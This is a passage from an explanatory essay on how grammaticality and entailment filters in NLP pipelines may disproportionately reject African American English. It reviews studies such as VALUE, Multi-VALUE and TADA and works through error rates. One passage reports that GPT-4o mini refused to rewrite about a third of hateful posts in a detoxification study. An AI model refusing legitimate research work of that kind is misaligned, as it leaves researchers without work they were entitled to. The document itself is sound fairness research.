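Two years later, Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021), from Facebook and Ohio State University, widened the filter in *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG* (natural language generation). They called a response acceptable only if it was both grammatical and semantically correct, meaning that it matched the input data. Linguists use "acceptable" more narrowly. The classifier takes the data and the response together and returns a single verdict, so a developer cannot tell which requirement a rejected sentence failed.

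Labelling thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so Batra and colleagues created training examples automatically. They trained generators on only a quarter of the data to make them weak, added random noise to a good generator's choices, and blanked out words for another model to fill in. Some of the resulting sentences were wrong and others were harmless paraphrases. The team sorted them by using an NLI model to compare each new sentence with the original in both directions.

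A sentence with filled-in blanks became an example of acceptable text if the model gave entailment a score of at least 0.95 in both directions. It became an example of unacceptable text if the model gave "neutral" or "contradiction" a score of at least 0.5 in either direction. The team discarded anything in between. For sentences made with random noise, the two cutoffs were 0.9 and 0.7.

In this design, the NLI model's mistakes become training labels for the acceptability classifier. If the NLI model misclassified an AAE paraphrase as different in meaning from its SAE original, the classifier would learn to reject it without anyone having made a judgment about AAE. Such cases were probably rare in this project, because the original sentences described things like restaurants, video games and monuments, and the generators had little AAE to imitate.

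The results also show that a filter's value depends on the quality of the generator. One test set contained 1,470 responses about setting alarms, of which only 102 were unacceptable. One version of the classifier kept 96.3% of the acceptable responses but caught only 33.9% of the unacceptable ones. Another caught 93.8% of the unacceptable responses but discarded 28.2% of the acceptable ones. Because most responses were acceptable, only 21.5% of those the second version rejected were unacceptable. Current language models garble sentences far less often than the small networks of 2019, so a filter with the same false rejection rate now discards mostly good text.

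Batra and colleagues were unusually explicit that their evaluation enforced the "prescriptive grammar of informal Standard American English", and they warned that such standards can perpetuate imbalances of power and may not suit every use. CoLA's compilers, by contrast, tried to remove violations of prescriptive rules. Under the Facebook team's standard, "He don't have no camera" is an error. The team did not measure how often its classifier rejected AAE.

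### Pruning counterspeech with CoLA

Facebook could pay people to judge tens of thousands of responses, but smaller projects can use CoLA, which is free and ready to use. *Generate, Prune, Select* (Zhu and Bhat, 2021) used it in a system that writes counterspeech, or replies that answer hate speech with facts or a broader perspective, as an alternative to deleting it. Zhu and Bhat wanted varied replies because existing systems tended to repeat lines such as "Please refrain from using such language."

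Their system has three stages:

1. A neural network trained on existing counterspeech generates tens of thousands of candidate replies.
2. A BERT model fine-tuned on CoLA labels each candidate grammatical or ungrammatical, and the system discards the ungrammatical ones.
3. For each hateful post, the system chooses the most relevant of the remaining replies.

Zhu and Bhat ran the system on three collections of hate speech. The second stage, a CoLA filter, cut the candidates from 30,000 to 15,400 for a collection from experts trained to counter hatred, from 30,000 to 17,900 for posts from Reddit, and from 40,000 to 25,400 for posts from the social network Gab. Altogether, the filter discarded about 41,300 of 100,000 candidates, rejecting from 37% for Gab to 49% for the experts' collection.

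Those rates count all rejected candidates, good and bad, so they are not false rejection rates. Many of the rejected candidates were certainly bad. In the paper's diagram of the system, the filter removes a reply beginning "I do not think the government does not it widely to our responsibilities" but keeps one beginning "muslims have the good to the right to build with any other countries". The filter therefore passed at least some text that is ungrammatical in every dialect. This fits Facebook's finding that classifiers trained on human errors can miss errors made by machines.

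Zhu and Bhat also tested the system without its filter, and its replies became less relevant, less well written and slightly more diverse. They measured diversity by the variety of words and phrases, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the extra variety included dialect.

Their ethics section lists questions to settle before anyone deploys such a system, including whether it can ensure fairness for different demographic groups or "speakers of different forms/dialects/vernaculars of English". They don't connect this question to the CoLA filter, and they didn't test it. With their data the filter probably removed little AAE, because the generator had learned from crowdworkers' and experts' replies and seems to have produced mostly standard English, apart from the garbling. The filter would matter much more if someone retrained the system on replies by Black social media users.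 Because it runs before the relevance stage, it could remove a relevant AAE reply before the system compared that reply with the hateful post.

### A zero for fluency

Researchers also use CoLA classifiers to grade systems. Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style, such as turning a tweet into Shakespearean English. A good rewrite has to be in the right style, keep the meaning and read well. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 earlier papers and found that only ten had measured fluency. Nine of those used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Unnatural strings of common words can have low perplexity, so Krishna and colleagues replaced it with a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA.

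They then combined the three requirements in a joint score:

J = (1/N) × Σ ACC(x) × SIM(x) × FL(x)

Here N is the number of test sentences, and the sum runs over all of them. ACC is 1 if a style classifier assigns the rewrite to the target style and 0 otherwise. SIM is a score for similarity of meaning. FL is 1 if the CoLA classifier judges the rewrite acceptable and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the measures sentence by sentence fixed a flaw in earlier work, which had averaged each measure over the whole test set before combining them. Under that method, a useless system could score highest. Krishna and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. On a test of formal and informal English, it scored 58.9 under the old method, ahead of two serious systems at 58.7 and 58.5. Its joint score was 7.3, compared with 20.0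 and 18.6 for the other two.

Because the scores are multiplied, a rewrite that the CoLA classifier wrongly rejects gets a joint score of 0. Suppose a system has to rewrite "He doesn't have a camera" in AAE and produces "He don't have no camera". The style is right, so ACC is 1, and SIM might be 0.9. If the classifier accepts the sentence, the rewrite scores 0.9. If it rejects the sentence, the rewrite scores 0, the same as gibberish. If the classifier wrongly rejects four of ten such rewrites, the average joint score drops from 0.9 to 0.54. Leaving the sentence in SAE would also score 0, because ACC would be 0.

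This example is plausible because Krishna and colleagues included AAE among the styles they tested. They assembled 15 million sentences in eleven styles, including AAE tweets from a corpus of geolocated posts that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor compiled in 2016. They also ran the CoLA classifier on original, unrewritten sentences. The table gives the results for nine of the styles.

| Original text | Share the CoLA classifier accepted |
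|---|---|
| American prose, 1990–2010 | 96.8% |
| English Bible | 87.5% |
| English tweets | 79.9% |
| Song lyrics | 78.9% |
| Transcribed telephone conversations | 63.1% |
| Shakespeare | 59.9% |
| AAE tweets | 56.4% |
| James Joyce | 48.2% |
| Romantic poetry | 40.2% |

The classifier rejected 43.6% of the AAE tweets, compared with 20.1% of English tweets in general. It also accepted transcripts of telephone calls, full of "uh" and false starts, more often than AAE tweets. The comparison with other tweets is the most useful because both groups contain abbreviations, missing punctuation and fragments.

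These figures are not false rejection rates for a dialect, because nobody checked which tweets were well formed. The two groups also came from different collections and were not matched for topic, length or spelling. An AAE tweet such as "ay yall everything good we did dat" combines a missing copula with informal spelling, and either could have affected the classifier's score. The low scores for Joyce and the Romantic poets suggest that the classifier penalizes many kinds of unfamiliar language. Krishna and colleagues warned in an appendix that fluency scores on these styles could mislead for this reason. AAE speakers would be disadvantaged either way, but a bias against informal spelling needs a different remedy from a bias against AAE grammar.

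The fluency term also lowered scores for systems that write AAE. In the setting that produced the most varied rewrites, the score for style and meaning alone was 23.6 for AAE and 22.7 for English tweets, so the system did about equally well at both. Including fluency cut these scores to 9.8 and 13.4, a loss of 58% for AAE and 41% for English tweets. Some of that loss was justified, since varied output contains more garbled sentences in every style.

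With the most cautious setting, the classifier accepted 71.6% of the system's AAE rewrites, compared with 56.4% of tweets by real people, but only 21% of those rewrites registered as AAE. A researcher who tuned a system to raise its fluency score could thus move its output away from the way AAE speakers write. Although no text was discarded, the fluency term changed which setting a researcher would choose for AAE. The most varied setting scored highest on style and meaning, but a more cautious one had the best full joint score, at 10.2 versus 9.8.

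### Human and machine rewrites in 2025

Researchers still use CoLA to score fluency. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) did so in *LLM in the Loop* when studying detoxification, the task of rewriting abusive text in inoffensive language while keeping its meaning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the toxic comments in ParaDetox, an existing dataset that pairs such comments with rewrites by crowdworkers. They then trained one copy of the model BART on the human rewrites and another on the machine rewrites, and compared their output.

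| BART's training data | Output judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original | Fluency (CoLA classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The experiment can't establish whether the 20-point gap in fluency reflects a penalty on the way people write, perhaps including their dialect. Nobody recorded the dialect of the comments or the rewriters. The scores are also for text that the two BART models produced, so any sentence that BART garbled lowers the score of the data it was trained on.

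Another, simpler explanation is that a person asked to detoxify a comment may change two or three words and leave its misspellings and fragments alone, whereas a language model tends to write a new, tidy sentence. The similarity scores fit this explanation, since the model trained on human rewrites stayed closer to the originals. So does a second experiment by Yuan and colleagues, on hateful social media posts. The CoLA classifier accepted 47% of the unchanged posts, 39% of the posts with only the toxic words deleted, and 76% of GPT-4o mini's rewrites. The reasons it rejected most of the original posts could include typing errors, fragments, slang and dialect, in any proportion.

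To isolate the effect of dialect, a researcher would have to score the same rewrite in SAE and AAE, with spelling and punctuation held constant. Even without that test, the gap matters in practice, because a developer who chose between the two datasets by fluency would pick the machine rewrites, which preserve less of what the original authors wrote.

In this project, the CoLA classifier only graded the output. GPT-4o mini did the filtering by answering yes or no to whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. Before these checks, GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of the 11,905 hateful posts. A second prompt recovered 474, which left 8,276. These refusals, a safety behaviour that nobody had designed as a filter, account for the whole 30% reduction, so the two checks apparently removed no hateful posts.

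### Checking meaning by inference

A grammatical sentence can still be false, so developers also use natural language inference (NLI) models to filter generated text. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. In the basic filter, the source text is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis. The system keeps the output if the probability of entailment is high enough, because entailment means that everything in the output follows from the source.

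Testing entailment in the other direction, from output to source, catches omissions, because an output that entails the source has left nothing out. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used both directions to check sentences that programs had written from databases. In their example, the database records that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The program wrote "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

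The check first uses a template to turn each fact into a simple sentence. It then tests with the NLI model whether the generated text entails each fact, and finally whether the facts together entail the text.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Pass |
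| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Invented detail |

Dušek and Kasner set no numerical threshold. A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three answers, and a system can discard any sentence that fails at least one check. Here the sentence fails two, because it omits the pub and invents the welcome for children. "Neutral" would have been a better answer to the first question, since a place that welcomes children could still be a pub, but the sentence would have failed that check either way.

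For descriptions of restaurants, the method agreed with a hand-built checking program 93% of the time. It rejected "cheap" for a price under £20, and "adult-only" for a restaurant that the database listed as not family-friendly. On a small set that experts had checked, its accuracy was 97.8% for sentences from a generation system but 70.0% for sentences from human writers. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejected about 2% of the accurate machine sentences and about 25% of the accurate human ones. Part of the difference came from one unreliable category in the data, and without it accuracy on human text rose to 76.5%. Dušek and Kasner attributed the weaker results on human text to its greater variety.

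If ordinary variation in standard English causes this many false rejections, unfamiliar grammar could cause more. But one of their observations suggests otherwise. The NLI check tended to pass sentences that were accurate but ungrammatical, while crowdworkers who were supposed to rate only accuracy marked them down. An NLI model may therefore accept a sentence with a missing "-s" or copula as long as the main words match. Errors are more likely when the meaning depends on the grammar. "He don't have no camera" contains two negatives, and a model that cancelled them out would infer that he has one. Rewriting NLI tests in AAE, as *VALUE* did, can measure how often such errors happen.

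Some developers compare meaning with a similarity score instead of NLI, which can create a similar problem. When Krishna and colleagues paraphrased their eleven styles, the average similarity between original and paraphrase was lowest for AAE tweets, at 65.1 out of 100, against 73.1 for English tweets and 77.6 for recent prose. Either the paraphraser lost more of the meaning of AAE, or the similarity model scored AAE paraphrases too low. A fixed cutoff of 70 would probably remove more AAE than standard text either way, but the discarded paraphrases would be good ones only if the similarity model caused the low scores.

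### Entailment in both directions

For paraphrase, entailment has to hold both ways. "Sue has a dog and a cat" entails "Sue has a dog", but the second sentence loses the cat. Jung, West and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*, used a two-way filter to build a training set of paraphrases from a small language model that could not paraphrase on request. Their filter keeps a pair of sentences x and y only if

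p(x entails y) ≥ τ and p(y entails x) ≥ τ

where p is the NLI model's probability and τ is the threshold.

A two-way entailment filter discards a good pair if the NLI model makes a mistake in either direction. Suppose a model compares "She BIN married" with "She has been married for a long time" and misreads the first sentence, as most of Rickford's white respondents did. It might score entailment at 0.95 in one direction and 0.40 in the other, and the pair would fail a threshold of 0.9. If a model wrongly fails 10% of good pairs in each direction, the filter discards between 10% and 20% of them, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

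Jung and colleagues needed a strict filter because most of the sentence pairs their method produces are unusable. They had GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, write 100 possible next sentences for each short passage, then paired every sentence with every other one, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs per passage. A few are paraphrases, but most are unrelated, such as "I wish to visit there sometime" and "I hate a long flight". The NLI filter removes the unrelated pairs.

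Two more filters follow. The first discards pairs that share too many words or have too similar a structure, since a paraphrase should differ from its source. A pair that differed only in dialect, such as "He walks to work" and "He walk to work", could easily be discarded as nearly identical. The second removes duplicates from the remaining pairs. It treats two pairs as duplicates if one source sentence entails the other, or if one paraphrase entails the other, and keeps the pair with the highest entailment score from each group of duplicates.

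The duplicate filter could remove AAE even if the NLI model interprets AAE correctly. For example, if one pair ends in "He don't have no camera" and another in "He doesn't have a camera", the model will find that each sentence entails the other, so the filter will treat the pairs as duplicates and keep only one. If the model's confidence is even slightly higher for SAE, the filter will keep the SAE version. The filter is meant to increase diversity, but it counts only differences in meaning, so it doesn't preserve differences in dialect.

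The effects of such choices can build up over several rounds of training. Jung and colleagues trained a second model on 400,000 filtered pairs, had it write new paraphrases, and filtered those the same way. The final dataset contains about 4 million pairs, and the filters affect anyone who trains on it, even if they never run the filters themselves. Jung and colleagues did not test any dialect, and GPT-2 XL probably wrote little AAE for the filters to remove. A developer who applied the same method to tweets or song lyrics would start with much more AAE.

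## The VALUE experiment: acceptability and inference models tested on African American English

Researchers can test whether a filter is harder on AAE by giving it the same sentence in SAE and in AAE and comparing the results. Ziems and colleagues wrote software that turns SAE sentences into AAE and applied it to GLUE, the set of language-understanding tasks that includes CoLA. The resulting benchmark, *VALUE*, tests acceptability and inference models, the two kinds that developers use as filters. Neither kind lost much accuracy on it, but later experiments with similar methods found far larger losses.

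### Rewriting a benchmark by rule

The software first parses a sentence, labelling each word's part of speech and working out which words depend on which. It then applies rules for 11 features of AAE. When a negated verb has an indefinite object, the negative concord rule negates the object as well, which produces "He don't have no camera". The copula rule drops "is" and "are" only where SAE would allow a contraction such as "he's". Other rules remove the "-s" from verbs, the possessive ending ("Rolanda bed") and some relative pronouns. Finally, the software replaces SAE words with AAE counterparts from the team's dictionary, including respellings such as "wit" for "with".

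The rules oversimplify AAE grammar in places. For example, the software picks between "been" and "done" at random, although they have different meanings. It has no rule for habitual "be", although AAE speakers pointed out sentences where one would apply, such as "Guatemala be accepting the Pet passport as proof of vaccination". The software also inserts features almost wherever it can, so the sentences contain more of them than most speakers would use. For this reason, Ziems and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test.

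The VALUE team also tried a neural alternative to its rules, Krishna and colleagues' style-transfer system. Its AAE was more varied than the rules' output, but it often changed the meaning. For example, it turned a sentence saying that the real market for filters was Dilbert's boss, not Mom and Dad, into "Dilbert not a momma or a dad lmao". Because the rules preserve meaning, the team could reuse GLUE's labels. Reusing them is reasonable for a task about meaning, but much less so for CoLA, which tests acceptability.

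### Checking the sentences with AAE speakers

The team checked its rules with workers from DataWorks, a Georgia Tech initiative that brings people from underrepresented and poorer communities into data work. All were AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community, and four helped design the task. Three workers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences.

The word "acceptability" distressed these speakers, so the team asked them whether the words made sense, and explained that this meant following consistent rules, as in a speaker's own internal grammar. The wording matters when collecting labels for a filter, because people who are asked "Is this acceptable?" may answer according to what teachers and employers tolerate. A classifier trained on their answers would then learn the stigma against the dialect as well as its grammar.

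By majority vote, the workers approved between 91.4% and 97.9% of the changes, depending on the feature. Unanimous approval from all three workers was less common, at 73.6% for negative concord changes and 57.9% for those with existential "it" or "dey". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.26. When nearly every answer is "yes", such measures can be low even if people mostly agree, so the majority figures are probably a better guide to the quality of the rules.

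Some of the disagreement was about style. Many GLUE sentences come from journalism, and some workers marked changes as errors because they were not used to seeing AAE in a newspaper. In another case, the software changed "Sally, who had cut her off" to "Sally, done cut her off", which one worker explained a speaker might say when getting angry while telling the story. The literal meaning is the same, but the tone is different, and labels for grammar or entailment do not record that difference.

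### A small drop on CoLA

Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the ordinary CoLA training set and tested it on both versions of the test sentences. Averaged over three training runs, its MCC (where 100 is a perfect match) was 56.3 on the original sentences, 55.6 on the AAE versions, and 55.7 with the grammatical changes alone.

A drop of 0.7 points seems to suggest that a CoLA classifier barely reacts to AAE. But the test contained less AAE grammar than its name implies:

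| Change | Share of the 1,063 CoLA sentences |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary or spelling | 51% |
| Uninflected verb | 17% |
| Dropped copula or other auxiliary | 15% |
| Constructions with "ass" | 9% |
| "Been" or "done" | 6% |
| Negative concord | 4% |
| Dropped possessive ending | 3% |
| Dropped relative pronoun | 3% |
| Existential "it" or "dey" | 2% |
| "Got" for "have" | 2% |

The grammatical changes listed here add up to 61%, so at least 39% of the sentences had none of them, or more if some sentences had several. Negative concord appeared in only about 43 sentences. The workers had not checked the constructions with "ass" because they found the topic sensitive.

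The acceptability labels are a bigger problem. Rewriting a film review in AAE doesn't change whether it is favourable, so its label still holds, but an acceptability label describes the form of the sentence, which the software changes. Warstadt and colleagues note that an unacceptable sentence in CoLA tends to closely resemble an acceptable one and to have a single identifiable flaw, so one rule can remove the flaw. For example, "The defendants denies the allegation" would become "The defendants deny the allegation", which is correct in both varieties but would keep the label "unacceptable".

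The rules can also produce identical sentences with opposite labels. CoLA labels "The defendant deny the allegation" unacceptable. If the software rewrote the acceptable sentence "The defendant denies the allegation", it would produce the same string and label it acceptable. No classifier could match both labels, and one that judged AAE perfectly would be marked wrong on the copy labeled unacceptable.

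*VALUE* reuses the original acceptability labels, though new ones from AAE speakers would solve this problem. For GLUE's other tasks, the team built test sets in which AAE speakers had approved the rewritten sentences or supplied their own translations. It did not build one for CoLA because it was unclear how to translate an ungrammatical SAE sentence into an ungrammatical AAE one.

### How a steady score can hide false rejections

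Even with perfect labels, a steady MCC would not establish that the classifier treated AAE fairly. The score combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer, so improvement on unacceptable sentences can offset new rejections of good ones. Suppose a classifier judges 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences in SAE and then in AAE, with these invented results:

| | SAE version | AAE version |
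|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences accepted | 630 | 606 |
| Acceptable sentences rejected | 70 | 94 |
| Unacceptable sentences accepted | 110 | 90 |
| Unacceptable sentences rejected | 190 | 210 |
| MCC | 0.557 | 0.564 |
| False rejection rate | 10.0% | 13.4% |

The classifier rejects 24 more acceptable sentences and 20 more unacceptable ones. Its MCC rises slightly, while its false rejection rate goes up by about a third.

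One would expect this pattern from a classifier that treats AAE features as faults. It would lower its scores for good and bad sentences alike. Some bad sentences that had scored just above the threshold would then fall below it, and each of these changes would raise the MCC.

The *VALUE* result makes the most extreme form of bias unlikely. If the classifier in this example rejected every sentence with negative concord, and such sentences made up 4% of each group, its MCC would drop by four points, from 0.557 to about 0.517. RoBERTa lost only 0.7 points from all the dialect features together, so it probably did not reject all such sentences, unless large gains elsewhere hid the loss. If nothing offset the new false rejections, three more per 1,000 sentences would lower the MCC by about as much as *VALUE* recorded. The published scores are compatible with either almost no extra false rejections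 or a moderate number.

### Other dialects, and a much larger drop

The team then extended its method to 50 dialects of English in *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), writing rules for 189 features. They took the features from eWAVE, an electronic atlas in which linguists record how common each feature is in each variety. The software always applies a feature that is obligatory in a dialect, and applies a rare one 30% of the time. Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects, only one of whom spoke urban AAE, checked about 19,000 sentence pairs. Each of the 92 rules with enough examples to assess was correct more than 81% of the time.

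*Multi-VALUE* tested models on answering questions, querying databases and translating, but not on CoLA or inference. In the question-answering test, the researchers rewrote only the questions, as if a dialect speaker were asking about a text in SAE. RoBERTa scored 81.8 out of 100 on questions in SAE, 81.5 in Chicano English, 79.1 in Appalachian English, 76.6 in urban AAE, 76.1 in Indian English and 68.8 in colloquial Singapore English. These models therefore work less well for speakers of other dialects too, and worse for some of them than for AAE speakers.

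Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, used the *Multi-VALUE* rules on GLUE, including CoLA and the inference task MNLI. They trained RoBERTa on SAE and tested it on five varieties:

| Variety | CoLA (MCC × 100) | MNLI (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 58.3 | 87.2 |
| Nigerian English | 23.7 | 84.3 |
| Indian English | 16.4 | 82.6 |
| AAE | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| Singapore English | −0.4 | 81.4 |

The MCC is 44 points lower for AAE than for SAE, compared with a gap of 0.7 in the original experiment. CoLA accounts for about 70% of the average gap between SAE and AAE across the seven tasks that Held and colleagues tested. Other models also scored poorly on AAE versions of CoLA. BERT scored 31.4 or 36.0, depending on the training method. In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) measured 21.1 for Google's FLAN-T5 and 26.3 for the May 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they tested on only 500 sentences. They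 gave no SAE scores for comparison.

None of these papers explains why the later results are so much worse. The most likely reason is that the newer rules change more of each sentence. If so, they also make more of the labels wrong, since each extra change could remove the original flaw or create a conflict.

Bad labels are probably not the whole explanation. When Held and colleagues trained RoBERTa on rewritten CoLA sentences with their original labels, its MCC on AAE rose from 14.1 to 40.2. If the labels had become mostly random, RoBERTa would have had little to learn from them. But that gain came from training adapters, small add-on modules that leave the rest of the model unchanged. Training the whole model on the same kind of data gave only 19.8, and BERT gained five points at most, so the evidence that the labels remained valid is weak.

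A low MCC is also a poor guide to how many good sentences a filter would discard. With the same 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences, a classifier that accepts 665 of the acceptable ones and 261 of the unacceptable ones has an MCC of about 0.14. Its false rejection rate is only 5%, but it would let through most of the garbled text. A classifier that accepts 210 acceptable and 50 unacceptable sentences also has an MCC of about 0.14, but its false rejection rate is 70%, so it would remove most of the good AAE.

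Held and colleagues concluded that most of the disparity was already in the pretrained model. Their adapters have far less capacity to learn from the training data than a fully fine-tuned model does, yet the average gap between SAE and AAE was nearly the same, at 8.8 points with adapters and 8.9 with full fine-tuning. Their conclusion fits the earlier evidence that CoLA mainly teaches a model to use grammatical knowledge it already has.

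All of these tests start from SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that AAE derived from SAE does not occur naturally, whether rules, a language model or human speakers do the rewriting. It favors starting instead with sentences that AAE speakers wrote and pairing them with SAE versions.

*Multi-VALUE* partially checks how much the rules distort the results. Speakers of Indian English and Chicano English corrected the rewritten questions. RoBERTa scored 77.7 on the corrected Indian English and 76.1 on the uncorrected version, so the rules exaggerated the 5.7-point loss by 1.6 points. For Chicano English, the scores were 81.6 and 81.5. There was no similar check for AAE.

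### Direct evidence on CoLA classifiers

No published study appears to have measured how often a CoLA classifier rejects well-formed AAE. *VALUE*, *TADA* and *DADA* report their CoLA results only as MCC.

The closest evidence still comes from Krishna and colleagues, whose CoLA classifier rejected AAE tweets more than twice as often as English tweets in general, although nobody had checked which tweets were well formed. The classifier also rejected human-written reference sentences from two style-transfer datasets, 10.3% in one of formal and informal English and 20.9% in one of Shakespeare. It accepted most of the sentences, and Krishna and colleagues took this as confirmation that it was valid. That may be good enough for ranking systems, but a filter with the same error rate would discard about one in ten sentences that people wrote in ordinary modern English. Some false rejection is therefore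 normal, and the question is how much higher the rate is for AAE.

Much of the data for a direct test already exists. The DataWorks team approved or wrote thousands of AAE sentences for the inference and sentiment tasks, and each has an SAE original. Running a CoLA classifier on both versions and counting the rejections would come close to measuring the two false rejection rates, but the *VALUE* paper does not report doing this.

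### Inference models on the same sentences

The evidence on inference models is better, because rewriting a sentence usually preserves its meaning and therefore the correct label. The main test is MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the original pairs. It correctly classified 83.6% of the SAE test pairs, 82.8% of the automatically rewritten pairs and 82.1% of the validated AAE pairs. It scored 83.0% when only the grammar was changed, so grammar accounted for most of the drop on the automatically rewritten pairs.

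The workers had approved the software's version in 3,489 of the validated set's 4,419 pairs and supplied their own AAE in the other 930. If the software had caused the errors by writing bad AAE, the model should have done better on this set, but it did slightly worse. But the comparison is loose because the sets contain different pairs, the paper gives no SAE score for the validated ones alone, and with this many pairs the accuracy has a margin of error of about one point either way.

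To find out which features caused errors, the researchers took pairs that the model had classified correctly, applied one rule to the hypothesis and counted how often the answer became wrong. An entailment filter would discard a good sentence only when the error turned an entailment into something else, and the last column shows how many errors did so. If the model changes its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", the filter rejects the pair either way.

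| Feature added to the hypothesis | Pairs tested | New errors | Entailments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion ("Can't nobody hear you") | 11 | 1 (9.09%) | 0 |
| Negative concord | 625 | 43 (6.88%) | 21 |
| Vocabulary or spelling | 4,902 | 290 (5.92%) | 150 |
| Dropped relative pronoun | 324 | 19 (5.86%) | 10 |
| Dropped copula or other auxiliary | 1,477 | 62 (4.20%) | 21 |
| "Been" or "done" | 457 | 14 (3.06%) | 5 |
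| Uninflected verb | 1,526 | 44 (2.88%) | 20 |

Negative inversion has the highest error rate, but that rate comes from one error in 11 pairs, so the true rate could be from below 1% to about 40%. The rate for negative concord is much more reliable, to within about two percentage points, and is clearly higher than the rate for uninflected verbs.

The 21 entailments lost under negative concord are 3.4% of all 625 pairs, but they should be compared with the number of pairs that were originally entailments, which the paper does not give. MNLI has about equal numbers of the three labels, so if a third of these pairs were entailments, the model lost about 10% of them. The same assumption gives about 4% for uninflected verbs. These rates are for a model that picks the most probable of the three labels. A filter that required an entailment probability of 0.9 could lose more.

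These error rates look high next to the overall drop of 0.8 points because the analysis counted only right answers that became wrong. The vocabulary changes alone produced 290 new errors, enough to lower accuracy by about three points in a test of some 9,700 pairs. The rewriting must also have turned many wrong answers into right ones, and the overall accuracy reflects the difference between the two. The analysis also didn't test harmless edits within SAE, such as replacing a word with a synonym, so some of the errors may come from the model's general sensitivity to small changes.

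### When two negatives cancel

Negative concord can lead a model to read a sentence as its opposite. For example, the premise "He doesn't have a camera" and the hypothesis "He don't have no camera" mean the same thing, so each entails the other. If a model treats the negatives in the hypothesis as cancelling out, it concludes that he does have a camera and that the two sentences contradict each other. An entailment filter would then discard the pair whichever sentence came first, and lowering its threshold slightly would not help, because the model would be confident in the wrong answer.

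The same mistake can make a filter accept a false statement. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes cleaning up with a little soap and water, and the original hypothesis is that you don't need any soap. The model correctly classified this pair as a contradiction. When the software changed the hypothesis to "You don't need no soap for the clean up", the model classified the pair as entailment. Entailment would be correct if the two negatives cancelled and the sentence meant that soap is necessary.

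Of the 43 errors under negative concord, 13 turned an entailment into a contradiction and 16 turned a neutral pair into one. That fits the idea that models cancel the negatives, but the rule did not always add a second negative. In the one printed example of an entailment becoming a contradiction, the software only replaced "is not" with "ain't". In another error, it changed "don't have the money" to "don't have no money", although the rule was supposed to leave definite phrases like "the money" alone. The published figures do not separate these cases from true double negatives. *Multi-VALUE* provides some support for the idea that models cancel the negatives, reporting that models switched from "yes" to "no" in question-answering tests when a question contained negative concord.

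The other features seem to cause less dramatic errors. When the hypothesis "Safed is a village that goes by numerous other names" lost the "-s" on "goes", the model's prediction changed from "entailment" to "neutral". Ziems and colleagues suggest that such changes reduce the overlap in words and phrases between the two sentences, which inference models are known to rely on. Some errors came from flaws in the test itself, such as when the dictionary changed "the right church" to "the rite church", which would also confuse many people.

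### A second test of inference

Dacon, Liu and Tang (2022), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Inherent Linguistic Bias of African American English through Inference*, found much larger losses. Their software, CODESWITCH, replaces words and phrases one at a time, without first parsing the sentence. They used it on both the premise and the hypothesis in MNLI and SNLI, an inference dataset based on photo captions. They then tested two sizes of BERT they had trained on the original SAE pairs.

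| Model | Dataset | SAE accuracy | AAE accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SNLI | 90.12% | 86.00% | 4.12 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 84.77% | 79.79% | 4.98 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 90.46% | 74.55% | 15.91 |
| BERT-large | MNLI | 84.47% | 67.35% | 17.12 |

Some of the errors were missed entailments. For example, given the premise "A woman wit a green headscarf, blue shirt n a very big grin", a model classified "Da woman very happy" as neutral, although the correct label was entailment.

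As that example shows, the test mixes grammar with spelling. CODESWITCH writes "da" for "the", "u" for "you" and "sumn" for "something", and the results do not separate these respellings from features such as copula absence. In *VALUE*, changes to vocabulary and spelling also caused more errors than most grammatical features did. Much of the drop that Dacon and colleagues measured could therefore come from unfamiliar spelling. Such a drop would still affect people who write this way online, but it is weaker evidence of bias against AAE grammar.

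Some of the sentences are also doubtful AAE. CODESWITCH turned "she is being weird to me" into "she been weird ta me", which describes how she has behaved up to now rather than what she is doing at this moment. Three annotators reviewed 800 pairs and thought, with high agreement (an alpha of 0.82), that most could have come from a native speaker, but they noticed that the software dropped the copula too regularly. Dacon and colleagues acknowledge that the software ignores the contexts in which speakers keep the verb.

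The much larger losses for BERT-large may have a technical cause. According to the paper's appendix, only the large model is case-sensitive. The published algorithm for CODESWITCH converts its input to lower case, although the printed examples keep their capitals. If the test sentences were in lower case, this would have affected only the large model, and part of its 17-point drop on MNLI would be due to the missing capitals rather than to AAE.

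Dacon and colleagues also trained BERT-large on both versions of the MNLI pairs. Its accuracy on the AAE version rose from 67.35% to 84.20%, close to its 84.66% on SAE. The rewritten sentences had therefore kept enough of their meaning for a model to classify them. But CODESWITCH produced the AAE sentences for both training and testing, so the model may have learned the software's patterns rather than the AAE that people write.

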